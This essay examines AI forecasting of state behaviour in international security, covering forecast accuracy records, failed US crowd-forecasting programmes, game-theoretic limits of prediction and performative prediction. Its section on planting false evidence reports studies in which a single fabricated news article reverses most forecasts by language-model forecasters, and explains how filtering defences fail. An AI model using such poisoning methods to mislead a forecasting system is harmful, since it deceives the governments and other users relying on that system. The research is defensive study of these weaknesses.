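Even a short record provides a little evidence about a forecast's accuracy. The chance of 20 years of peace is 36% if the annual risk of war is 5%, and 12% if the risk is 10%. Two peaceful decades are therefore about three times as likely under the lower risk, and should make an official somewhat more confident in a tool that forecasts 5%. A war in the first year would be twice as likely under the higher risk, so it should reduce her confidence only slightly.

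A failed prediction counts more against a forecaster who was confident. Suppose a good forecaster's 95% predictions come true 95% of the time, while a bad forecaster's come true half the time. The bad forecaster's predictions then fail ten times as often. American claims about Iraq in 2003 had been very confident, so it was reasonable for European ministers to trust American intelligence less after they proved wrong. But one failure nearly twenty years earlier, on a different kind of question, was weak evidence about whether American claims about Russian troops were reliable.

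The official could try to lengthen the record by including other countries. A tool that covered 185 pairs of states would make enough forecasts in a single year. But the outcomes would not be independent, because one war can draw in several states. Most conflicts in the record would also be between smaller neighbours, and a tool could be well calibrated on those but badly wrong about nuclear powers.

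She could also check the tool's forecasts of the steps that come before a war, such as mobilisations and border clashes, which are more common than wars. This would show whether the tool could predict military preparations. In 2021, however, the allies mostly agreed about Russia's preparations and disagreed about whether Putin would invade.

### Crowd forecasting in the US government

American intelligence agencies have already had forecasting methods more accurate than their usual ones, but hardly used them. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why.

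In 2010 the intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where employees traded options using points instead of money. For example, an option might pay one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 0.60 points meant that traders collectively put the chance of a test at 60%. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited them.

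No agency wanted to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took it on and then gave it back to IARPA, which had helped start it. IARPA decided that its job was to develop new methods, not to operate them, and the money ran out in 2020.

The Good Judgment Project's forecasts were even more accurate. The agencies used the project's training materials, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to include its forecasts in a finished report.

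| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Policymakers don't see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Few people know the method's record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Analysts are too busy to try it |
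| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust a method they can't follow |

Some analysts had reason to see the market as a threat, because it gave a junior employee's forecast the same weight as a senior expert's and produced a numerical record of who had been wrong. Others thought it was pointless. One analyst had assumed the forecasters were bored and "did not have an actual job". A former user of intelligence argued that most major decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

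The claim about 20% and 40% is wrong when a government's cost-loss ratio falls between those figures, but a minister who hasn't put a value on the outcomes can't tell whether it does. CNAS (2017), a Washington think-tank, argued that to use accurate forecasts, agencies would need to think in probabilities, work out how much each outcome matters, and be able to change course when a forecast changes.

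The low figure for transparency may be misleading. Samotin and colleagues based their percentages mainly on answers to a question about how to make new forecasting projects permanent, which prompts people to talk about budgets and offices. When they asked what a report should include alongside a crowd forecast, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method. One said that policymakers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which neither project regularly supplied. The sample was also small, and most of the people in it had links to forecasting projects. Horowitz also co-wrote both aircraft studies, so much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers.

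Many interviewees thought a single powerful supporter could solve the problem. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast in every report, analysts would have a reason to include it. Sixty percent of interviewees said the agencies should require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Some of the others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

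In 2021 *Keeping Score*, a white paper from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, urged the government to try again. A later report (Perry World House, 2022) welcomed a new pilot by the National Intelligence Council but warned that building a platform would not be enough. It blamed bureaucracy for the earlier failures and cited Britain as evidence that a government could do better.

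Britain's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by a certain date. Participation is a good sign, but thousands of Americans had taken part in the prediction market too. Ministers changing their decisions because of the forecasts would be stronger evidence that they believed them.

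American crowd forecasting has continued outside the agencies. In October 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative was still scoring questions, and its website listed a joint project with Cosmic Bazaar. This, too, is evidence that people are making forecasts, but it doesn't show whether officials use them.

### Whether officials would treat AI differently

AI forecasts avoid some of the problems that made the prediction market fail. A sceptical minister can question a language model about its forecast and get an explanation and a list of sources. Using the model doesn't require thousands of volunteers or a new office. An official can consult it alone, before a meeting, without asking colleagues to accept that a junior analyst's guess is as good as theirs.

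There is also some evidence that people trust an unproven AI more readily than an unproven human. When Horowitz and Kahn described an adviser as still in training, people were more likely to follow it if it was an AI than if it was a human. When they described the adviser as fully tested, people were more likely to follow the human. Many governments will be using forecasting tools that they haven't tested much, so the first result may be more relevant.

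British and American officials warned Zelenskiy of a Russian invasion for months, and CIA director William Burns flew to Kyiv to brief him in person, but they did not persuade him. He objected because of the economic cost of preparing and his view of how Russia behaved. An AI system could have given him a better estimate of the risk, but he might have dismissed it for the same reasons.

An AI forecast from abroad could also arouse the same suspicion as the American warnings did. In November 2021 Zelenskiy sent an official to tell European leaders that Washington was inventing the war scare to put pressure on Russia. A government that received an alarming forecast from an American company's model might wonder whether the company or the US government had influenced it, and would have no long record of war forecasts to settle the question.

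Bureaucratic resistance may persist. An AI tool that outperforms analysts threatens their status more than crowd forecasts from their own colleagues did, and it leaves the same numerical record of their mistakes. fp21 cites research showing that policymakers often ignore predictions, and better software won't necessarily change that.

A good explanation can also lead leaders to trust a forecast more than they should. A language model can write a fluent case for a 10% chance of war or for a 40% chance, and a minister may find either convincing. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors now tend to look plausible instead of obviously wrong. They cite research suggesting that people check a system's advice best when its design pushes them to verify it independently. The research also suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

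Officials will probably accept AI forecasts most readily on routine questions, such as next month's oil price or the result of a foreign election. They can check the tool's record on these questions, and the forecasts rarely call for drastic action. The risk is that officials stop checking. They are more likely to disbelieve a forecast of a major war, because it would require expensive action against an event that most people find hard to imagine. If so, better forecasting would give a state many small advantages but might not help it in the crisis where it had the most to gain.

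Individual leaders could disrupt this pattern. If the interviewees are right that one senior supporter can get an agency to use forecasts, then one senior sceptic can probably get it to stop. A state could therefore gain or lose much of its forecasting advantage when a new government takes office, even if its software stays the same.

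## How a state can resist being predicted

A government that knows a rival is forecasting its decisions can make some of them at random, as the attacker in the route example does. It can also hide the evidence that the rival's tool needs, plant false evidence, or commit itself so firmly to a course of action that the rival gains little from knowing the government's aims.

### Hiding strength and weakness

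States may have reasons to create new secrets as well as keep existing ones, as the political scientists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed in 2008. In their model, two states start with no secrets from each other, each invests in its military in private, and then they bargain. According to *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), the model shows that states deliberately create ambiguity about their strength.

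A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A offers B a share of a prize worth 1, and they fight if B refuses. B can secretly arm beforehand at a cost of 0.1. If B has armed, war is worth 0.5 to B (before subtracting the cost of arming) and 0.3 to A. If B hasn't, war is worth 0.2 to B and 0.6 to A.

If A were sure that B was unarmed, it would offer only 0.2, so B would do better to arm. If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 0.5, and B could save the 0.1 by secretly not arming. B therefore has to keep A guessing. Let *q* be the chance that B has armed. A gets 0.5 from the high offer, which B always accepts. The low offer gets A 0.8 from an unarmed B and a war with an armed one. A is indifferent between the two offers if

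0.5 = 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*

which gives *q* = 60%. B is indifferent about arming if A makes the low offer a third of the time. War breaks out when an armed B receives the low offer, which happens in 20% of cases.

| A's tool | How often B arms | Cases that end in war | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Reveals whether B has armed, and B doesn't know | 60% | 0% | 0.62 | 0.32 |
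| Reveals whether B has armed, and B knows | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A gains from the tool only while B is unaware of it. Once B knows, it always arms, and A has to make the high offer every time. The tool prevents every war, but B's extra spending on weapons exactly equals the losses those wars would have caused.

Arming can take years, so a state that is unarmed when a new forecasting tool appears may first try to hide its weakness. In this example, an unarmed B gets 0.2 if A can see its weakness and averages 0.4 if A can't. Hiding its weakness from the tool would be worth up to 0.2 to B, so a better tool could lead states to conceal more. *AI prediction services and risks of war* compares this with states turning to new kinds of secrecy and espionage after satellites made the physical world easier to observe.

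Better observation could also lead to less arming. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) leaves open whether espionage and inspections would increase or reduce arming. In a model that Monteiro developed with Alexandre Debs and summarises in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, rivals would attack a state if they saw it making an investment that would quickly shift the balance of power. A state that knows its rivals can see everything therefore doesn't start investing. In the invented example, by contrast, B arms more because A has no chance to attack before B finishes.

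Secrecy also has a military drawback, because hidden weapons don't deter anyone. Meirowitz and colleagues quote the film character Dr. Strangelove, who complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it.

Hiding can also look like an admission of weakness. If every strong state displayed its forces, a rival could assume that any state hiding its forces was weak. But strong states sometimes have reason to hide too. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that an opponent who doesn't know a state's strengths may choose a worse strategy against it. A forecasting tool that treated secrecy as a sign of weakness could therefore make the serious mistake of judging a strong state weak.

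A state can also learn new things about itself that its rival's forecasting tool doesn't account for. Gibilisco and colleagues give the example of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999, which Moscow held partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. In their model, a state has the strongest reason to run such tests when it expects an offer it would only just accept, because a small discovery could change its answer. A tool that let one state offer its rival the least it would accept would therefore encourage the rival to run secret tests, and the results could make the tool's estimate out of date.

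### Planting false evidence

Governments have long staged displays to mislead each other. The Soviet Union flew jets with fake missiles in its parades, and Serbia put cardboard tanks in its towns during NATO air strikes. A state could also try to mislead a forecasting system by planting a false story in the news.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested how a false article affects the forecasts of five recent models, using 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets. For each question, they added one false article to an archive of real news, written to support an answer they had picked in advance. When a model was shown the article, it reversed between 74% and 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. A genuine article in the same position changed the forecast a third as often.

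Three systems also searched the archive for themselves. One was a simple system that searched once. The other two were copies of the AIA Forecaster and an xAI system, which are more elaborate and rank near the top of ForecastBench. The table shows the share of forecasts opposing the false article that switched to its side.

| Topic | Simple system | Copy of AIA Forecaster | Copy of xAI's system |
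|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sport | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 30% | 46% | 57% |

The elaborate systems searched so thoroughly that they found the false article in about 90% of runs. Wide reading is AI's main advantage as a forecaster, but here it also made the systems easier to mislead. Some of the reversals are probably noise, however, because the simple system reversed 33% of its opposing share-price forecasts but found the article in only 17% of runs.

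Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, got similar results with small open models on 500 ForecastBench questions whose answers were known. One false article pushed 56% of the forecasts they targeted across the 50% line. Five balanced articles on the same topics pushed 30% across, so false content explains only part of the effect. Attributing an article to a major news agency rather than an obscure website made almost no difference. A version of the system that filtered articles more strictly was more accurate in normal use but slightly easier to mislead, because the filter removed genuine articles faster than false ones.

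A tool's accuracy record may not show that false articles are swaying its forecasts. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, average accuracy barely changed, because the false articles improved forecasts whenever the answer they supported turned out to be right. In one of Lu and Zhang's tests, false articles supporting "no" improved the average score, because the answer to 85% of the questions was "no".

A government that plants a story about itself knows its own plans, so it can always push a rival's forecast towards the wrong answer. The rival might never find out that it was misled, because the story was meant to hide the worst deal the government would accept, and that would stay secret.

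Defences exist, but they make the tool worse even when nobody is attacking it. Zhang and Stadie tested one that removes suspicious passages and another that makes separate forecasts from different parts of the news and uses the middle forecast. Each stopped a single false article, but a more persistent attacker could defeat both. When used together on ordinary news, they changed 29% of the system's decisions and discarded 39% of the genuine articles. A state could therefore reduce the value of a rival's tool just by making the rival afraid of false articles.

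These experiments probably exaggerate how easily a state could fool a foreign ministry. The archives in Zhang and Stadie's study held two weeks of news, and nobody had published a denial of the invented events. Outside the experiment, a false report of a cabinet resignation would bring denials within hours, and the ministry could ask its embassy. A false story is more likely to fool the ministry if few people can check it, such as a story about a private argument among ministers. The experiments also measured changes in forecasts, but officials might have doubted the new forecasts.

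A government that plants false news to mislead a rival's forecasting tool can also mislead its own citizens, allies, investors and forecasting tool, since they all get the same news. If the rival discovers the lie, it learns what the government wanted it to believe. False news is also much less useful against a state that can read the government's private messages, as Britain could at the London conference in 1930.

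The effect can also be hard to control. Zhang and Stadie tried publishing two false articles that supported opposite answers, expecting this to make the models' forecasts less certain. Instead the models gave confident forecasts, and the researchers couldn't choose which answer those forecasts favoured. A state that spread contradictory rumours about its willingness to fight might convince a rival that it would back down.

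### Binding commitments

A commitment can protect a state even from a perfect forecasting tool. In the earlier bargaining example, A expects 0.5 from a war. If its tool shows that B would lose 0.2 by fighting, A demands 0.8 and leaves B with 0.2. But suppose B's parliament has passed a law against accepting less than 0.4 and can't quickly repeal it. A can then get at most 0.6 without a war. That is still better than fighting, so A accepts it, and B gets twice as much as before without hiding anything.

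B can't set the minimum too high. If the law set it at 0.55, A would get only 0.45 and would rather fight. B therefore needs to estimate the least A will accept before passing the law, and a state without a good forecasting tool is more likely to misjudge this. The law would also stop B from making a sensible concession if circumstances changed.

A's tool can make B's commitment more or less credible. *AI prediction services and risks of war* suggests that better forecasts of public opinion would make it easier to believe a leader who says that voters would never accept a retreat. This works only if public opinion is firm and lasting. If the tool showed that voters were divided or likely to lose interest, A could call the bluff of B's leader.

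### Why a perfect predictor can lose at Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. States play something similar when each threatens a war that neither wants. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A stands firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without prediction, each side can use a mixed strategy, choosing at random whether to yield or stand firm. If B yields with probability *q*, A averages 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) by yielding and 4*q* + (1 − *q*) by standing firm. The two averages are equal when *q* is 50%. If both sides yield half the time, each averages 2.5, and they collide in a quarter of cases.

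Now suppose A can predict B's choice perfectly and will respond in its own interest, and B knows this. If B yields, A will stand firm and B will get 2. If B stands firm, A will predict this and yield, because yielding gives it 2 and a collision gives it 1. B will then get 4. B therefore stands firm, and A gets 2, which is less than it averaged without foresight.

This result comes from the political scientist Steven Brams, who was studying how an all-knowing being would fare in games against ordinary people. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983) considers all 78 distinct games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. The paradox occurs in six of them, including Chicken. Elsewhere in the same book, *Superior Beings*, Brams cautions that such results are ways to think about a question and have no empirical evidence behind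 them.

The size of A's loss also depends on how the two sides would have played without the tool. Chicken has two other equilibria, in which one side always stands firm and the other always yields. A would lose nothing by becoming a perfect predictor if it already had a reputation for yielding, but its payoff would fall from 4 to 2 if B had always yielded to it.

B gains because A's foresight turns B's private decision into a commitment that A can see. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), which studies players who can pay to find out what another player will do, likewise compares paying for the prediction to paying to let the other player commit.

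Sometimes both states benefit when one can predict the other. Suppose B wants a loan from A, but A refuses because it expects B to cheat. If A could predict B's behaviour, B would have a reason to be honest, and A could make the loan. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes a similar game in which A sometimes trusts B without checking and sometimes pays for a prediction, while B is sometimes honest and sometimes cheats. Some cheating remains because prediction costs money. If B were always honest, A would stop paying for predictions, and B could start to cheat. Still, a state that makes itself completely unpredictable may lose agreements that depend on trust.

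### When more information hurts its holder

Information can't hurt someone who faces no opponent. According to the teaching website Game Theory 101, this is because a person can ignore information that doesn't help. The port manager in the storm example loses nothing by receiving a bad forecast if she doesn't act on it.

A can't escape so easily in Chicken. It would like to ignore its prediction of B and stand firm, but this would help only if B believed A would do so. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Olbrich and Jost, 2014) describes the same problem wherever moving first is an advantage, because the second player does worse by seeing the first player's move.

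Neyman (1991) argued in *The positive value of information* that it is misleading to compare a game in which a player has some information with one in which the player lacks it, because the opponents' knowledge changes too. He instead placed both situations inside one larger game in which only that player's information improves, and proved that the player can't end up worse off. In Chicken, the tool would help A if A kept it secret.

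| A's situation | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25% |
| Perfect tool, and B doesn't know | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Perfect tool, and B knows | 2 | 4 | 0% |
| Perfect tool, but A visibly commits to standing firm first | 4 | 2 | 0% |

If A has a tool that secretly predicts B's choice, A yields whenever B stands firm and stands firm whenever B yields. B still chooses each option half the time, so both sides average 3. B gains too, because the two sides never both stand firm.

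The paradox can't occur in a contest where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In the route example, warnings that are right 75% of the time cut the attacker's average from 3.75 to 2.14, even if the attacker knows about them. If the attacker didn't know and kept to its old strategy, it would average 1.88. The defender still gets about 86% of the benefit of a secret tool when the attacker knows about it.

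### Testing the Chicken result

Real tools make mistakes, so let *a* be the chance that A's tool is right, whichever choice B makes, and assume that A always acts on its forecast. B then averages 4*a* + (1 − *a*) by standing firm and 2*a* + 3(1 − *a*) by yielding. Standing firm is better whenever the tool is right more than half the time, so the result doesn't require a near-perfect tool. With a 90% accurate tool, B averages 3.7 and A averages 1.9 if B stands firm, even though they collide 10% of the time.

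But these payoffs make a collision only slightly worse than yielding, and in a nuclear crisis it would be far worse. If a collision is worth −100 to each side, B should stand firm only if A's tool is more than about 98% accurate. If the tool is 90% accurate, B does better to yield, and A's payoff averages 3.9. A slightly unreliable tool can therefore serve A better than a perfect one, because B can't count on A to foresee a collision and yield.

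The predictor can also commit first. If A visibly makes itself unable to yield before B has chosen, B gets 2 by yielding and 1 by colliding, so B yields. A forecasting tool might help A do this by warning it that B is about to commit. But both sides risk rushing to commit, leaving neither able to stop.

Brams also shows that the paradox can disappear under different rules, in which the players make a first choice and can then change it in turn. Suppose both sides have yielded and B considers standing firm to raise its payoff from 3 to 4. A could respond by standing firm too, which would reduce both payoffs to 1. B would then do better to yield again, leaving A with 4 and B with 2. If B foresees this, it keeps yielding and both sides keep their 3. This sequence is plausible in a trade dispute, where two countries can put up with high tariffs for a month before one gives in, but it won't work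 if a nuclear war starts as soon as both sides stand firm.

The paradox is therefore most likely to matter in a dispute where a collision is painful but survivable, the equipped state can't commit first, and its opponent is confident that the equipped state will act on an accurate forecast. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because governments often ignore forecasts.

### Hiding the tool itself

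In both the arming example and Chicken, the state with the forecasting tool does best if its rival doesn't know about it. That state would have good reason to hide what it can predict, and perhaps to pretend that its forecasts are poor. Britain similarly hid its codebreaking from the Americans in 1930.

A state's success in crises can reveal that it has a forecasting tool. In the Chicken example, a quarter of crises end in a collision when neither side can predict the other. At that rate, the chance of getting through ten crises without a collision is about 6%, so after ten peaceful crises B should suspect that A can predict its choices. A could remove the suspicion only by colliding on purpose. However, serious crises between the same two states are rare, so a secret tool might stay secret for decades. A tool used every week in trade talks would be much easier to detect.

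Secrecy also makes the tool harder to use well. If only a few officials know about it, fewer people can check its record or notice its mistakes, and ministers may be reluctant to make an expensive decision based on forecasts from a system they have barely heard of. The state also can't openly share the forecasts with allies.

Some states will want their rivals to know about their forecasting tools. NATO publicised its model of Russian behaviour partly as a warning, and a state may deter cheating on an arms treaty by showing that it can catch it. But a government might also exaggerate what its tool can do to deter rivals, so public claims are a poor guide to who is ahead. Silence doesn't show that a state is behind, either. China has announced no AI system for predicting other governments' decisions, but it would have a reason to keep a very good one secret.

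## Forecasts that change the events they forecast

If a radio station warns of a traffic jam, drivers may take another road and the jam may never form. Such a forecast is *self-defeating*, because people's response makes it wrong. A forecast can also be *self-fulfilling*, meaning that people's response makes it come true. For example, if a newspaper warns that a bank is about to fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the warning.

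*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) traces the difference to how people respond to one another. Drivers are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and bank customers are "trackers", who do the same as others. A government can be either. It may arm if it expects its neighbours to arm, but send no aid to a threatened country if it expects its allies to send enough.

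Both effects depend on people acting on the forecast, though neither requires anyone to deceive the forecaster. Both are therefore more likely when governments trust a forecasting tool than when they ignore it. For example, the American warnings of an invasion had little chance of preventing it because Ukraine's president doubted them.

### An attack that a warning could prevent

The numbers here are invented for illustration. An attack has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast prompts the threatened state to take defensive steps, which discourage the attacker, and a higher forecast prompts more of them. If the forecast is *f*, the true chance of an attack becomes

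0.6 − 0.5*f*

A forecast of 60% cuts the true chance to 30%, so the forecast is much too high. Only a forecast of 40% matches the true chance that results from it.

Now suppose the leaders instead do nothing if the forecast is below 50% and mobilise the army if it is 50% or above. Mobilising cuts the chance of an attack to 20%.

| Published forecast | True chance if leaders respond gradually | True chance if leaders mobilise at 50% |
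|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 30% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |

In the last column, no published forecast is correct, because any forecast below 50% leaves the true chance at 60% and any forecast of 50% or more reduces it to 20%.

A forecast can change the event it predicts even if it is kept secret from the public. If only three ministers see it, but they order the same defences as they would have if it were public, it changes the event just as much.

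### When a correct forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing them could make them wrong. But as Palacio-Vera explains, Grunberg and Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election polls the same year.

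The gradual response in the example shows why. A forecast of 0% is too low because the true chance is then 60%, and a forecast of 100% is too high because the true chance is then 10%. As the forecast rises from 0 to 100%, the true chance falls smoothly, so at some point the two must be equal. If leaders instead mobilise when the forecast reaches 50%, the true chance drops suddenly from 60% to 20%, and no forecast equals the true chance.

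Finding the correct forecast is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know how far people will believe the forecast. If the leaders in the example only half trust the tool and so respond half as strongly, the correct forecast is 48%. If they ignore it, the correct forecast is 60%. If the forecaster assumes full trust and publishes 40%, but the leaders only half trust the tool, the forecast will be 10 points too low.

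In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Sudden jumps are also common in government, because many decisions, such as whether to declare martial law, are all or nothing. Grunberg and Modigliani's proof that a published forecast can still be accurate assumes there are no such jumps. That assumption may fail in the crises where leaders most want a forecast.

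### Retraining a tool on its own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that rates a loan applicant as risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Data on borrowers who paid ordinary rates would not show this extra risk.

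Developers usually respond to such errors by retraining the model on newer data. In the gradual example, attacks would happen 30% of the time after a forecast of 60%, so the retrained tool would forecast 30%. Its next forecasts would be 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, before settling at 40%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*, because retraining no longer changes it.

Retraining settles down only if people's reaction is mild enough. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a sufficient condition:

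ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly outcomes respond to a change in the model, while γ and β describe the curvature of the error measure. For squared error, which the Brier score uses, γ and β are equal in this example, so a one-point change in the forecast must change the true chance by less than one point. In the example, the true chance changes by half a point. If it changed by a full point, the tool would alternate between 60% and 0% and never reach the correct forecast of 30%.

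Each round of retraining also requires enough cases to estimate the true chance of the event. Telling a 30% chance from a 60% chance takes about 20 comparable crises, by the same kind of test that needed 185 forecasts to tell a 5% risk from a 10% risk. Drone attacks are frequent enough to make this practical, but invasions are so rare that a tool forecasting them might never finish one round.

More than one forecast of the same event can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a forecast of war at 50% or more makes a government mobilise, which alarms its neighbour and raises the chance of war from 10% to 80%. A forecast of 10% would then be correct, and so would a forecast of 80%. If a tool is repeatedly retrained on outcomes, it will settle at 10% if it starts at 30%, and at 80% if it starts at 60%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, notes that retraining can end at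 different points depending on where it starts. The tool that settled at 80% would be perfectly calibrated, and its users might never learn that a forecast of 10% would also have been correct.

When leaders mobilise only if a forecast reaches a threshold, no single forecast is stable. The tool in the first example would alternate between 60% and 20%. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that, however people react, a forecaster can restore stability by choosing at random among several models. The tool could publish 50% a quarter of the time and just under 50% the rest of the time. Leaders would then mobilise a quarter of the time, and attacks would happen in 50% of cases, which matches the average forecast.

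This solves the mathematical problem but is of little use to a minister, who sees a forecast of about 50% every time. Perdomo (2025) acknowledges this weakness in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showing that forecasts can pass very demanding calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### Two tools that forecast each other

Forecasting a rival state's actions is harder when the rival also has a forecasting tool. To forecast whether state B will mobilise, state A's tool has to account for what B's tool will forecast about A. That forecast depends in turn on how B's tool accounts for A's, and so on. Records from before either state had a tool contain no examples of this interaction.

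The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that patterns in past data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their expectations. Giving both governments a forecasting tool could disturb old patterns in the same way.

In another invented example, two states each mobilise in 20% of disputes before they have forecasting tools. Once they have them, each state's chance of mobilising is 10% plus 0.8 times the chance its tool gives that the rival will mobilise. Tools trained on the old disputes forecast 20%, so each state mobilises 26% of the time. After retraining, the tools forecast 26%, and the true figure rises to 30.8%. With further retraining it keeps rising towards 50%, and each forecast is too low because it matches the previous round. This assumes that each state responds to a threat by mobilising. If warnings made states more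 cautious, tools trained on the old disputes would give forecasts that were too high.

Tools that are stable separately can also be unstable together. In the original example, a second tool with the same effect as the first would make the true chance of an attack 0.6 − 0.5*f*₁ − 0.5*f*₂, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two forecasts. If both tools start at 60%, the true chance falls to 0%. Both then publish 0%, and the true chance returns to 60%. But if each tool moves only halfway towards its new estimate, both reach the correct forecast of 30% in one step and stay there.

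Piliouras and Yu (2022) prove a more general version of this result in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*. In their model, several forecasters predict the same outcome, and each pushes it away from its own forecast. The forecasts settle if everyone adjusts slowly enough. But at any given speed of adjustment, they can become chaotic once the forecasters' combined influence is large enough. A tiny difference at the start then leads to very different forecasts later. The paper's example is a market that more and more hedge funds enter, each moving prices in proportion to its capital.

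This gives one precise meaning to the Chatham House report's warning of unpredictable results. But Piliouras and Yu use a simple mathematical model and simulations, not real AI forecasters. A dispute between two governments also has far fewer participants than a financial market, and the governments may not retrain their tools on its outcome.

A more sophisticated tool would account for its own influence instead of just retraining. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) treats competing forecasters as players in a game and distinguishes the result of retraining from a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own model. Players can reach that equilibrium only if they know or can learn how their own decisions affect the data. The paper tests its methods partly on data from ride-share companies, which adjust their decisions far more often than states come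 close to war, so states would have fewer chances to learn these effects.

### When both tools use the same model

AI forecasters are usually modified versions of a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude, according to Astral Codex Ten. Two rival foreign ministries could easily buy tools that run on the same model, even if they buy from different companies.

Their forecasts might then be wrong in the same crises. If each tool makes a serious mistake in 10% of crises and the mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of crises. If they always make mistakes in the same crises, both will be wrong in 10%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the figure is 5.5%. A government that assumed the errors were independent would put much more trust in agreement between its tool and an ally's than it should.

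Some anecdotal evidence, including the closely matched forecasts about respiratory infections, suggests that different AI systems give similar answers. Scott Alexander also asked FutureSearch's and Preseen's systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's 2.2%. The two systems may agree because both are right, or because they share a source of error. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, suspected that the question was too unlike the ones on which forecasters have proved themselves.

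The harm done by a shared error depends on the situation. If both sides' tools overestimate state A's chance of winning a war by the same amount, the two states can still agree on how to divide what they are disputing, although B will get less than it should. In a game of Chicken, a shared belief that governments usually back down would be more dangerous, because each side might stand firm in the expectation that the other will yield.

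A shared forecast can also help states coordinate. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, study players who repeatedly choose their best response to the same public prediction. If the prediction is calibrated in the sense they define, it is often close to a Nash equilibrium. In the game of Chicken, a public forecast that A will yield and B will stand firm gives each side a reason to act as predicted, so they avoid a collision. But A might reasonably object to forecasts that always favor B, and two states may not face enough crises for repeated play to have this effect.

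When rival states use the same model, each can also predict the other's forecasts more easily. B can run the model on public information about itself to learn roughly what A's tool will forecast, then choose a course of action to which the tool gives a low probability. A could reduce this risk by adding secret information or using several models.

According to one trader, competition between similar tools has already affected prediction markets. The Preseen developer who made nearly $2m on Kalshi told Alexander that he could not do so again, because he had already used his AI to take most of the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

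### Scoring a warning that worked

If a government prevents an attack because of a warning, the warning looks like a false alarm. The table shows what would happen in 100 such crises with the gradual response from the first example.

| Tool | Attacks in 100 crises | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 60%, and leaders ignore it | 60 | 0.24 |
| Forecasts 40%, and leaders act on it | 40 | 0.24 |
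| Forecasts 60%, and leaders act on it | 30 | 0.30 |
| Forecasts 80%, and leaders act on it | 20 | 0.52 |

The tool that prevents the most attacks has the worst Brier score. Even the tool that forecasts 60% and halves the number of attacks scores worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. An agency that judged its tools by Brier scores alone would prefer a tool whose forecasts leaders ignored.

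The table leaves out the cost of the defensive steps, and a tool that always exaggerates would probably lose its users' trust. But a forecasting contest among people who can't affect the outcome is a poor guide to how a tool will score once a government relies on it. A state could discard a useful tool because it seems to raise too many false alarms, or keep a useless one because the state assumes it prevented every predicted attack that didn't happen.

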